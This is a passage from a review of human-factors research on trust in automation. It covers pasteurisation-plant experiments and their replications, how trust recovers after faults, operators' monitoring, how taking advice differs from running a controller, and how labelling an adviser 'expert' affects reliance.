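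New acquaintances usually learn about each other by watching what the other does. A new operator may instead have read a manual stating what a controller is for but seen very little of its performance. Trust can then be based first on purpose and only later on performance. A label such as "expert" is also available before any performance, which would let the analogical process begin early. If the operator had watched the pump for a week before anyone explained it, trust should begin with performance instead.

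This explanation of the reversed order is plausible, but it would have explained the predicted order equally well. To test it, an experimenter would have to vary which information operators receive first and see whether the basis of their trust changes accordingly. Muir and Moray varied the pump's errors instead.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Jieun Lee ran the pasteurisation experiment twice at Tsukuba, about three decades after the original. The first replication had twelve male students, but three let the plant crash, leaving nine for the analysis. To match the original participants' training more closely, the second used twelve engineering students, six of them women. Two crashed the plant, leaving ten. The table shows which rating best predicted overall trust at each point and how much of the variation in trust it explained.

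| Point in the experiment | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | Dependability, 90% | Dependability, 86% |
| After the first training session | Dependability, 92% | Dependability, 71% |
| After the last training session | Dependability, 86% | Faith, 72% |
| After running the error-free plant | Dependability, 90% | Dependability, 81% |

Neither replication reproduced the original order or the order Muir had predicted. FORRT's catalogue of replications therefore lists the published version of the first attempt as a failure on its page for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Jieun Lee suggests that people now meet automation everywhere and so approach a new machine differently from how students did in the 1980s.

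The ratings of dependability and trust may have agreed because the questions were so similar. The dependability question asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is very close to asking how far the operator trusts the pump. The original study used the same questions in English, so their wording can't explain the whole difference in results, though the Japanese translation may have brought them closer together. In the first replication, ratings of dependability and predictability also overlapped so much at two of the four points that the analysis could not properly separate them. The samples were so small, with six people in one study and nine or ten in the others, that a few answers could change which rating came first. It would be unwise to base conclusions or designs on any particular order.

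The replications also differed from the original on competence. Muir and Moray had found that competence ratings predicted trust better than responsibility ratings, but in the first replication responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine plants. The two questions were again very similar, however. The competence question was whether the pump produced the requested flow, and the responsibility question was whether it did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system. Both are about ability, and neither has much to do with Barber's idea of a duty to others. The results therefore agree that trust follows perceived ability in a broad sense. These terms are loose enough that Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, matches Muir and Moray's "competence" with his own "robustness" and their "dependability" with his "usefulness",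 while conceding that others may read the words differently.

The replications supported part of the original finding on the effect of errors. A display with a variable error lowered overall trust by about eight points out of 100 in the first replication and about nine in the second. Errors in the flow itself had no clear effect on overall trust, although they had lowered it in the original study. Yet a constant error in the flow was the fault that made the operators lose milk. In the second replication, they scored 83.6% with this error and 89.6% without it.

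Trust can fall when output is unharmed, as Muir and Moray found, and can persist when output suffers. In interviews after the first replication, nine of the twelve students said they had known something was wrong, but they couldn't tell errors in the display from errors in the flow. They may have blamed the pump for errors they saw on the screen.

The link between trust and use was much weaker at Tsukuba. Trust had a modest correlation with automatic use in the first replication (0.31) and almost none in the second (0.09). Students left the pump on automatic for 63.9% of the time in the first replication and 26.9% in the second, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Growing familiarity with automation can't fully explain the increase from the original study, because both Tsukuba groups were students at the same university within a few years of each other.

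Habit may be part of the reason. On the error-free plant in the second replication, average automatic use was 30%, with a standard deviation of 48.3 percentage points. Those figures would result if three of the ten students had left the pump on automatic throughout and the other seven had never used automatic control. If people pick a mode and stay with it, small changes in their trust will not predict much about which mode they use.

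### How trust recovers after a fault

John Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, examined how trust changes from one trial to the next. According to Spain, participants completed sixty trials with a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser, and could put its pumps and heater under manual or automatic control. One pump occasionally malfunctioned, either slightly or badly. Participants rated their trust after every trial. They lost more trust after larger faults, and after a severe fault their trust did not return at once.

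Lee and Moray described this pattern with a time-series model, in which trust on each trial depends partly on trust on the trial before. A model of this kind has the form

*T*ₜ = φ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₁*P*ₜ + *a*₂*P*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₁*F*ₜ + *b*₂*F*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *T* is trust, *P* the plant's performance, *F* the size of the fault and *e* random variation. The subscript *t* marks the current trial and *t* − 1 the previous one. The carry-over coefficient φ says how much of the previous trial's trust remains. The other coefficients give the effects of performance and faults, and *b*₁ is negative because a fault lowers trust.

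To isolate the carry-over, suppose an operator's trust is normally 8 on a ten-point scale and a single fault reduces it to 4. If performance returns to normal and the fault has no further effect of its own, the 4-point gap is multiplied by φ on each trial. The values of φ below are only illustrative.

| Trials since the fault | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust when φ = 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
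| Trust when φ = 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

After four faultless trials, an operator with φ at 0.6 has regained most of the lost trust, while one with φ at 0.9 still trusts the pump much less than before. An operator's trust therefore depends on the pump's recent history as well as its present condition, and the operator may trust a pump repaired this morning less than its condition warrants until tomorrow.

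A fault that continues is harder to explain. As Jieun Lee describes the 1992 results, trust was lowest when the fault began and then partly recovered while the fault went on. If the fault took 2 points off trust on every trial and φ were 0.6, trust would instead keep falling towards a level 5 points below normal. The model's performance terms can account for the recovery, because operators learn to compensate for a bad pump, the plant then produces more juice, and the better results raise their trust. Operators might also get used to a fault they can anticipate, and the plant's output alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

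### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone did not predict whether operators would use automatic control. In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray found that the best predictor was the difference between trust in the automatic controller and self-confidence in manual control:

*D* = *T* − *C*

where *C* is self-confidence. Operators tend to use the controller when *D* is positive and to take over when it is negative. For example, a veteran who rates the controller at 6 and her own skill at 8 will probably run the pump by hand. A trainee who rates the controller at only 4 but his own skill at 2 will probably leave it on automatic. The trainee relies on the controller more although he trusts it less.

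*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), the doctoral thesis by John Lee behind these papers, reports that a time-series model with trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment obtained similar results with different faults. The biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, are an important part of the model because they allow one operator to favour manual control and another to favour automatic control, whatever their ratings of trust and self-confidence. The percentages describe the whole model, so trust's contribution must be smaller.

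The second Tsukuba replication provides a rough check. The pump was on automatic for 31.5% of the time in the 33 cases where a student's trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and for 25.3% in the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Automatic use was lowest, at 17.6%, in the eight cases where the ratings were equal, but these are too few, and from a group of only ten students, to be strong evidence.

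### Handing work to a person

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used two process-control simulations to compare trust in automation with trust in a supposed human partner in an equivalent situation. In the first experiment, trust was related to task allocation in the same way for both, but the relationship was weaker when participants believed the partner was human.

This supports Muir's decision to borrow from theories of trust between people, though trust may not govern behaviour equally strongly in both cases. People may, for instance, leave work with a colleague they distrust because taking it away seems rude, or keep work they could safely hand over because they don't want to look lazy. They have no such reasons with a pump controller. The experiment changed what participants believed about the partner while keeping the situation equivalent, so it could isolate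 the effect of a description, which experiments that change the machine's errors cannot do.

### Trust and monitoring

Of these results, Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitored trusted automation less bears most directly on checking. In his fourth experiment, John Lee recorded which information operators used to control the plant and likewise found that they monitored untrusted automation more often. He also analysed the order in which they consulted this information and found that some patterns were associated with poor performance. So how often an operator looks at a controller is an incomplete measure of how well they supervise it.

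Neither result establishes that trust itself reduces monitoring, because a fault in these plants both lowered trust and gave operators a good reason to watch more closely. An operator who felt no distrust might still look more often at a pump that had just malfunctioned, to keep the vat from emptying. To separate the effect of trust from that of the fault, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing the machine's reliability.

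Jieun Lee cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers received different introductions to an automated driving system. Those whose introduction promoted trust relied on the system more and paid less attention. Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who had been told about a system's limitations trusted it less at first than drivers who had not. What people are told about a controller can therefore affect how they supervise it, at least before they have much experience with it.

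*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on poor monitoring, which did not depend on measuring trust. In a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored gauges for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to notice and correct. They missed many more of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected the failures efficiently in either case.

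When reliability was steady, people missed failures if they had several tasks but not if they had only one, so steady reliability does not seem to have simply made them careless. People with several tasks probably moved their attention from the gauges to the work they had to do themselves. A change in reliability may have prompted them to look at the gauges again.

Moray objected to calling this complacency. In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), he argued that a missed failure doesn't show that someone monitored too little, because even an operator who divides attention optimally will miss some failures. He calls monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic".

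A simple example shows why he is right. Suppose a gauge shows a failure once an hour, at an unpredictable moment and for ten seconds, and each look at it takes one second. An operator who looks every ten seconds will catch every failure but spend six minutes of every hour on that gauge. If other tasks leave only three minutes an hour for it, the operator can look only every twenty seconds and will miss half of the failures. A researcher who counted only the missed failures would call this operator complacent, even though nobody could catch more without neglecting something else.

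Moray's objection leaves open whether the participants in 1993 were monitoring at the best rate. In the sampling model of the same kind of flight simulation, people with constantly reliable automation had a higher penalty, which suggests that some participants were not. Most of the pasteurisation studies had no such model to compare their operators with.

### Trained students and frequent faults

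Simulated plants are very useful for studying trust because experimenters can choose when the equipment fails, whereas they can't deliberately break a pump in a working dairy. Muir and Moray introduced the errors themselves, so they could show that errors caused a loss of trust. Lee and Moray could follow how trust recovered because they asked for ratings after every trial.

This control requires faults to be much more common than they usually are at work. If a controller failed once in a thousand trials, only about 6% of participants would see a failure in sixty trials, and the experimenter would learn very little. In the pasteurisation design, eight of the nine plants had an error in the flow, the display or both. At Tsukuba, participants were also told in advance that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective. People who expect trouble are likely to keep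 watching, so these studies probably underestimate how much monitoring declines after years of smooth running. They provide better evidence of how trust changes just after a fault than of how it builds up without faults.

Training has a similar effect. The students practised until they could run the plant themselves, so they had a realistic alternative to the controller and some ability to recognise its mistakes. An untrained person might have no choice but to leave it on. Jieun Lee points out that the students also knew the simulation was safe, whereas rail operators can't ignore even minor errors. Lee suggests this is one reason a study of professional rail operators by Balfe and colleagues found predictability to be important to trust.

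Working engineers may not mean the same thing by trust as the students in these simulations. Ashleigh (2002), in *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, found that control engineers' idea of trust depended on the context they worked in, and that they put more emphasis on making trust observable. A student's mark on a line between "not at all" and "extremely high" may capture little of this. The student also sees a production score at the end of a run, which gives quick evidence of how well the plant is working, whereas someone who takes advice may wait much longer to learn whether it was right.

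## How advice differs from control, and what should carry over

Whether a finding about pump operators also holds for people who take advice depends on how control and advice differ. For example, if a pump runs too slowly, the operator can watch the vat fill up, but a wrong message about valve 3 changes nothing in the plant until somebody acts on it. Six differences matter for checking: whether the person can see the machine's output without relying on it, how soon and how clearly the machine's errors show, who acts, whether the person could do the work alone, whether the machine gives reasons, and whether the decision concerns a continuing process or a single claim.

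### Seeing the output without relying on it

An operator who has switched the pump to manual can't see what the controller would have done. Lee and See argue that kinds of automation differ greatly in how much people can observe without relying on them. If a machine marks possible targets on a screen, people can see how well it does even when they don't rely on it, and can divide their attention between the marks and the raw image. If a machine carries out an action, people can observe how it performs only while they rely on it.

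So distrust of a controller tends to preserve itself. Lee and See suggest this is one reason operators' trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes reliable again. This effect could also turn a small difference between two operators into a large one. An operator who trusts the controller just enough to switch it on sees it work and trusts it more, while one who trusts it slightly less runs the pump by hand and learns nothing about the controller. After a month, the first operator may use the controller all the time and the second may never use it.

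Advice has an advantage here because the message about valve 3 appears whether or not the operator believes it. A sceptical operator can look for the fault independently, compare the results, and so learn whether to trust the advice without following it. The advantage is smaller for a chatbot, because someone who has stopped asking it questions gets no answers to compare. The operator also needs a way to check the message, since the message itself does not show whether it is right.

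### How soon and how clearly errors show

A controller's errors usually show up in the process, often within minutes, although the *Royal Majesty* drifted unnoticed for a day, and the students at Tsukuba knew that something was wrong but couldn't tell a faulty pump from a faulty display. Someone who takes advice may get very little evidence of whether it was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give as examples long-term investment, where the result arrives years later, and college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Even a prompt result can be ambiguous, because a plant may have recovered for some reason other than the recommended repair.

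The number of results a person learns makes a great difference to what they know about a machine. Suppose a controller and an adviser are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent. An operator who sees all 60 of the controller's outcomes meets at least one error with probability

1 − 0.9⁶⁰ = 0.998

A user who learns the outcome of only 6 of 60 pieces of advice meets at least one with probability

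1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

The operator will see six errors on average. More than half of the users will see none, although the adviser was probably wrong several times. Six good results are weak evidence of accuracy, since an adviser that was wrong three times in ten would produce them 12% of the time. In the spacecraft simulation by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure made people less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Many users of an adviser with the same error rate would never see a failure that could warn them.

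The calculation assumes that the six known outcomes are a fair sample, which they may not be. An operator who drains the line whenever the adviser reports a stuck valve will discover most of the false alarms, but may never learn about the stuck valves that the adviser missed.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who never learn whether advice was right still form an opinion of the adviser. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. The workers gave an answer, saw a computer model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, without ever learning which answers were correct. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first twenty cases. The model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them for every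 group.

People then saw ten cases that people usually felt unsure about, and this time the model made the same predictions for everyone. People followed it more if it had agreed with them more in the first part. The effect was modest, and only the highest and lowest levels of agreement differed clearly, but the trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong. The high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate, though it wasn't.

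In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants after the first twenty cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, people relied more on the model if they had been given the higher figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a clear effect. A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied less on the model when it contradicted them on cases they felt sure about, but only if the cases where it agreed with them were also mostly ones they felt sure about.

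These experiments measured whether people followed the model, but they could not measure whether people checked it, because participants had no outside evidence to consult. If people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, they should check less when an adviser agrees with them. They should also come to trust an adviser that often agrees with them, which would make them less likely to catch its later mistakes.

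Agreement can be a fair guide in some conditions. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, set out the arithmetic for questions with two possible answers. If the user is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser in 66% of cases, and with a 60% accurate one in 54%. Over ten cases, that is only about one extra agreement with the better adviser. A user who can only guess (*a* = 0.5) will agree half the time whatever the adviser's accuracy, so agreement is least informative for the people who most need advice.

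Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with a task in which people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard from one of four virtual advisers. When the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own, the more accurate advisers had more influence, even on people who received no feedback. The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Without feedback, people rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no reliable effect on these ratings, though it slightly affected how far the advice moved people's answers. With feedback, both accuracy and agreement affected the ratings, but accuracy had the larger effect. Each experiment had only 46 participants, half of them without feedback, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

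An expert system can't easily be independent of the people it advises. If its builders took the rules from the plant's own technicians, the program will tend to make the same mistakes as the technicians. Its wrong advice will then seem sensible to them, and reassure them when they should have read the gauges.

### Who acts, and who could do the work alone

The controller changes the pump speed itself, but an operator has to order the new valve. Having to act might make people feel more responsible and therefore more willing to check. Lee and See report a related explanation from Lewandowsky and colleagues for why trust was less closely tied to delegation when the partner was supposedly a person. Operators may feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine, but feel that they share responsibility with a human partner. If so, an adviser that resembles a human specialist might make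 its user feel less responsible than a plain display would, even though the user performs the same act.

Telling people they are responsible may not be enough to make them check. *Check the box!* tested this with computer advice on choosing job applicants. On the first task, participants made responsible for the decision clicked slightly more often on one level of the system's information than the control group (32.0 clicks against 27.5), but spent less time there (207 seconds against 234). Individuals varied widely, so neither difference means much.

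Users' own ability differs more sharply between the two settings. The students in the pasteurisation studies could run the plant by hand, but many people ask for advice because they can't do the task. They may follow an adviser they barely trust because they have no better idea.

Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid that fits this account. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who knew the streets had an alternative to the advice, and they could probably also recognise a bad route. The study does not separate these two explanations. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

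Practice at a task may help people supervise its automation. After participants in a flight simulation experiment took a monitoring task back from the automation for ten minutes, they became much better at detecting its later failures. A plant could try something similar with advice by asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the adviser's. This would keep their skills in use and give them something to compare with the advice, but it would also encourage them to judge the adviser by whether it agrees with them.

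### Advice in words, with reasons

Unlike a pump controller, which shows a number, an adviser makes a claim in words, and the wording can affect how people receive it. Lee and See cite research in which software's phrasing affected its appeal, even though the phrasing had nothing to do with accuracy. Phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones.

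An explanation that points to a gauge can make a check easier and more likely to find an error. But an explanation may also sound so sensible that the operator doesn't check. Oduor, in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, found that showing users a decision aid's algorithm, whether as text or as a diagram, affected their reported trust. A study of checking would also need to record whether users then used the explanation to find evidence or stopped after reading it. Research on pump controllers offers little help here because the controllers gave no reasons.

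### Taking over a process or accepting a claim

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied automation, on the two general tasks left to the operator of an automated system, which are to monitor it or to take over. A person who receives advice instead has to accept or reject a proposal. The literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* treats responding to proposals as a separate type of interaction, which it found in six of the studies it reviewed. In one of these, people acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected the automation's suggestions for keeping aircraft apart.

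A supervisor repeatedly decides whether to check an automatic controller, so one missed check may not matter. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance of noticing a lasting pump fault at each check. If the checks are independent, five of them will reveal the fault 97% of the time. A user who checks each piece of advice once, equally well, will catch half of the errors and may have no second chance before draining the line. How often people check is therefore the natural measure for a controller, while for advice it matters more whether they check at all before acting.

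However, an operator can check a diagnosis before anything irreversible happens, unless the fault itself is urgent. With automatic control, an operator who notices a pump failure is already losing milk.

Some advice falls between the two cases. A car navigation system gives a new instruction at every junction, and a driver who misses a mistake soon has evidence of it from the next street sign. In this respect, the system is more like a controller than like a program that recommends an operation.

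### Acting on a message and trusting silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance, which is staying inactive when it gives none. In ordinary usage, reliance also includes acting on a warning. Meyer later made the distinction between compliance and reliance central to *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

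The two responses should depend on different errors. Suppose the valve adviser assesses the plant 1,000 times, and a fault is present 20 of those times.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser displays a message | 18 | 20 |
| Adviser displays nothing | 2 | 960 |

Only 18 of the 38 messages (47%) are right, so the operator should read the gauges before draining the line. But 960 of the 962 silences are right, and an operator who searched the plant after every silence would make 481 searches for each fault found. An operator could sensibly doubt this adviser's messages and trust its silence, a difference that a single rating of trust would not show.

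Following advice to replace a valve is compliance. Leaving a pump on automatic while no alarm sounds is reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, and so is not looking for a leaking seal because the adviser has displayed nothing about it. The finding that operators monitor a trusted controller less is therefore better evidence of whether people overlook what an adviser missed than of whether they check what it tells them. A chatbot is harder to classify because it answers every question and so is rarely completely silent, but its answers can still leave something out. If it lists three causes of low flow and omits a fourth, a user who looks only for those three is assuming that nothing else needs checking.

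Trust may also affect how people respond to a system's messages more than how they respond to its silence. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that a system's errors affect behaviour through trust only if the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the system involves risk. A recommendation presents the user with a choice, but when a system is silent, an operator may not notice that doing nothing is also a choice.

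Meyer's experiment also points to a difficulty with checking advice. Students used a warning indicator in a visual detection task modelled on controlling a production process. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and were still responding to worthless ones at the end. The worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. An advisory system that highlights a suspicious gauge in red may help users find it but make it harder for them to judge the reading independently.

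### One kind of trust or two

Despite all of these differences, trust could still be the same thing in both settings. Lee and See's review supports this view, since trust helped to explain how operators used pumps, how drivers reacted to imperfect traffic information, and how people used aids for spotting targets. On this view, the pump operator and the person taking advice have the same attitude towards their machines, and differ only in their feedback, skill and opportunity to check.

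The theory of monitoring can also carry over from control to advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* applies models of supervisory monitoring to decision aids. In these models, people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. The rule for when a check is worthwhile has the same form for a pump as for a diagnosis, though the quantities differ. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applies a general finding about automation, that higher accuracy increases automation bias, to systems that advise on prescriptions.

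Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, are more doubtful. They point out that everyday automation tends not to need the continuous, intense monitoring that a process plant does, and that its consequences tend to be less severe. They asked 146 military cadets, students and older adults to read short stories about technology in banking, health, transport and consumer electronics. Trust depended on a combination of the domain, the reader's group, the system's reliability, and whether it supplied information or made decisions. Participants only read about the systems, so the study measured their attitudes and not whether they would check a system's output. The result is also consistent with a single kind of trust that varies with circumstances.

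Research on trust in automation began with simulated plants but also includes many studies of decision aids. Pak and colleagues cite a review by Hoff and Bashir of 127 studies, of which 95 (74.8%) concerned automation that selects decisions and only five (3.9%) concerned automation that carries out actions. A claim about "trust in automation" may therefore already be based on studies of decision aids, so readers have to check which kind of system the participants used.

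An experiment could test the two positions by training people to diagnose faults unaided, showing them the result of every piece of advice, and updating the advice continuously. If these people trusted and checked their adviser just as pump operators trust and check a controller, advice and control would differ only in degree. If they still checked advice given in words less than operators check an equally reliable pump, feedback and skill could not fully explain the difference.

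### Predictions for advice

Even where the conditions match, a result can transfer only in part. In flight simulations, people handling several tasks missed failures of steadily reliable automation, and Lee and See report the same outcome with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. However, when Pearson et al. (2016) gave 126 participants conflicting advice from a person and an automated tool about the safest route for a convoy, trust in the automation fell as workload rose. A busy person may check advice less while also trusting it less, so the table's prediction about workload applies only to checking.

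The other predictions also depend on the controller findings being correct, although several of those findings come from small groups of students and the link between trust and use was weak at Tsukuba.

| Finding about controllers | Condition it depends on | Does advice usually meet it? | Prediction for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust follows perceived competence | Operators see how well the machine performs | Only where users learn the outcomes | Without outcomes, trust follows agreement, reputation or a label |
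| Trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually | Faults are visible, and so is good performance afterwards | Advice stays visible, but its errors may not | Hidden errors cost little trust; after a known error, trust can recover even if users ignore the advice for a while |
| Operators use the controller when they trust it more than themselves | They can do the work by hand | Yes for specialists, often no for novices | The rule fits specialists better; novices may follow advice they hardly trust |
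| Operators settle into fully automatic or fully manual control | They can't observe the controller while it is off | No, unless users must ask for the advice | Less all-or-nothing use, except with systems that people can simply stop consulting |
| Operators monitor a trusted controller less | They can look at the process separately from the controller | Only if users have independent evidence and can interpret it | Trusted advice gets fewer checks where a check is possible, and its omissions get fewest |
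| People with several tasks miss failures of steadily reliable automation | Failures occur without an announcement | Yes for omissions, no for explicit messages | Busy users overlook what the adviser left out; they notice its messages but may act on them unchecked |
| Distrust of one machine does not spread to an independent one | Operators can tell the machines apart | Often no, when one adviser covers many subjects | An error on one subject may reduce trust on others, and success may raise it without good reason |

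## Experiments on advisers presented as experts

To test whether the word "expert" reduces checking, a researcher would have to give people identical advice under different labels and count how often they check it. The best-known experiments do not follow this design. Some use only one label, and most record whether people followed the advice rather than whether they checked it.

### An expert system that was always wrong

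Researchers can give people a system that makes mistakes and see whether they accept its advice. Will (1991) did this with expert and novice engineers, who used a faulty system for interpreting well tests. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, used an expert system that was always wrong. According to Spain, participants judged three law cases with the help of this system and an attorney's notes, which were always right. Nobody told them that the system was wrong and the notes were right, but they had independent evidence and could have caught every error by reading it carefully.

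Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system on all three cases and 35 disagreed at least once. Overall, participants reportedly agreed with the wrong advice 79% of the time. Those who always agreed felt they had made less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

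The recall scores are better evidence of this than the effort ratings because they don't depend on people's impressions of how hard they worked. But people could score low because they skipped the material or because they read it without taking it in, as some participants in the spacecraft simulation did with their readings.

There is also a problem with the comparison, because participants sorted themselves into the two groups by their own answers. Someone with little interest in law might read carelessly, remember little and accept whatever answer was on offer, whoever it came from. Luck may have played a part too. If everyone had the same 79% chance of agreeing on each case, independently of the others, the share who agreed all three times would be

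0.79³ = 0.49

or about 35 of the 71 participants. The actual number was 36, so the split in agreement alone is no sign of two kinds of people, one trusting and one sceptical. The differences in effort and recall suggest that the groups did differ in some way, but they don't show what made them differ.

The more basic flaw Spain identifies is that Dijkstra did not compare different levels of expertise. Every participant received advice from the same expert system. They might have agreed just as often with a program introduced as a student's first attempt, in which case the system's apparent expertise would not explain their agreement.

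Another weakness was that the advice was never right. A participant who rejected computer advice on principle would have got every case right without reading the notes. The experiment could have shown who could tell good advice from bad only if some of the advice had been right.

### The same argument from a machine and a person

A year earlier, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, had compared expert systems with human advisers. Their 84 participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than people who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as "if this, then that" rules.

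In the law experiment, people who always agreed with the system thought the cases were easy. They may have seen no need for effort because the cases seemed easy from the start, but the finding about ease suggests that the system's advice may itself have made the cases seem easy. How this would affect checking is unclear. A user who thinks a problem is easy may see no reason to look further, or may feel more able to judge the answer.

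People do not always rate machines so highly. In *Out with the humans, in with the machines*, Prahl and Van Swol asked participants to make forecasts for either humanitarian planning or management. Some had a human adviser, some had a machine, and some had one replaced by the other halfway through. Participants rated the human advisers as more expert and more useful. This and the earlier result could both hold, since a machine can seem more objective than a person without seeming more expert, and the machines in the earlier experiment had "expert" in their name.

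Forecasting experiments usually measure the use of advice by how far people move towards it. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, explains the logic. The participant makes an estimate, sees the adviser's, and then makes a final one. A common way to express the result is

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a manager first forecasts sales of 100, receives a forecast of 140 from the adviser and settles on 130, *w* is 30/40, or 0.75. It would be the same whether the manager had looked up last year's sales or deferred to the adviser, so *w* measures how much the manager relied on the advice, not whether the manager checked it.

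Prahl also found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the automated adviser had replaced a human. If this holds, an expert label may lose its value faster on a machine than on a person.

### Expert and novice luggage screeners

Madhavan and Wiegmann made the missing comparison between expert and novice advisers in 2007. According to Spain, their participants completed 200 trials of a simulated luggage-screening task, in which they had to stop bags containing contraband. Each group had a different adviser, which was either a person or a machine, supposedly an expert or a novice, and right 70% or 90% of the time.

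Participants trusted a machine presented as an expert more than an identical one presented as a novice. When the machine was right 70% of the time, they also followed the expert more at first, but the difference faded as they learned how accurate the machine was, and by the end they followed the novice more. They thought the expert was more reliable than the novice when the machine was right 90% of the time, but less reliable when it was right 70% of the time.

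Over 200 bags, an adviser that is right 70% of the time makes about 60 mistakes, and one that is right 90% of the time makes about 20. With 60 mistakes, people perceived the adviser labelled as an expert as less reliable than the one without that label, rather than equally reliable. The perfect-automation schema predicts this reversal. Twenty mistakes did not have this effect, so people seem to have forgiven the expert a moderate number of errors.

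*Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005), a doctoral thesis that used a similar luggage task, compares machines with people more directly. Participants depended more on "novice" machines than on "novice" people. After "expert" machines made errors, however, participants' use of the machines' advice dropped significantly relative to their use of advice from "expert" people. Participants still said they trusted machines more than people, so asking them only about trust would not have revealed the drop in use.

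Spain reviews two other experiments that also changed the description of a machine. Mayer told people to expect good, average or poor performance from an automated aid for managing a warehouse. Those who expected good performance depended on it more, but only in the first session. Merritt and Ilgen described a luggage-screening machine as either accurate and dependable or inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. They found that people's perceptions of the machine influenced their trust more than its real characteristics did.

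The way an adviser is described can have a strong effect at first that later disappears or even reverses. These experiments packed many decisions into a short time. An operator who receives one diagnosis a week, and doesn't always learn whether it was right, would need years to see 60 mistakes. The first session of one of these experiments is therefore probably a better guide to that operator's behavior than the last.

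### Two descriptions of one radar aid

Spain presented the same target-detection aid under two names, each with a different description. In the first description, the "Super Contrast Detector" came from the nation's top military research firm, had highly effective algorithms, had set the standard in recent tests and was already in use in the Middle East. In the second, the "Contrast Detector" came from a small technical college, had relatively ineffective algorithms and had fallen short of the standard, and the Department of Defense was still considering whether to give it a limited field test. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could begin.

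On each trial, a radar image appeared for one second. On three quarters of the trials, the aid then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence rating of 25%, 50% or 75%. On the other trials there was no message. The ratings were accurate, since a target was present in 25%, 50% and 75% of the corresponding images. Participants decided whether there had been a target and immediately learned whether they were right. Each participant completed 192 trials in about an hour.

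Spain analysed data from 106 of the 115 participants. Eighty had the aid, with 40 given each description of it, and the rest had no aid.

| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust in the diagnosis after each trial (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Overall trust at the end of a session (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| How often people reported a target when they had the aid's advice | 58% | 52% |
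| How often people reported a target that was not there | 51% | 45% |

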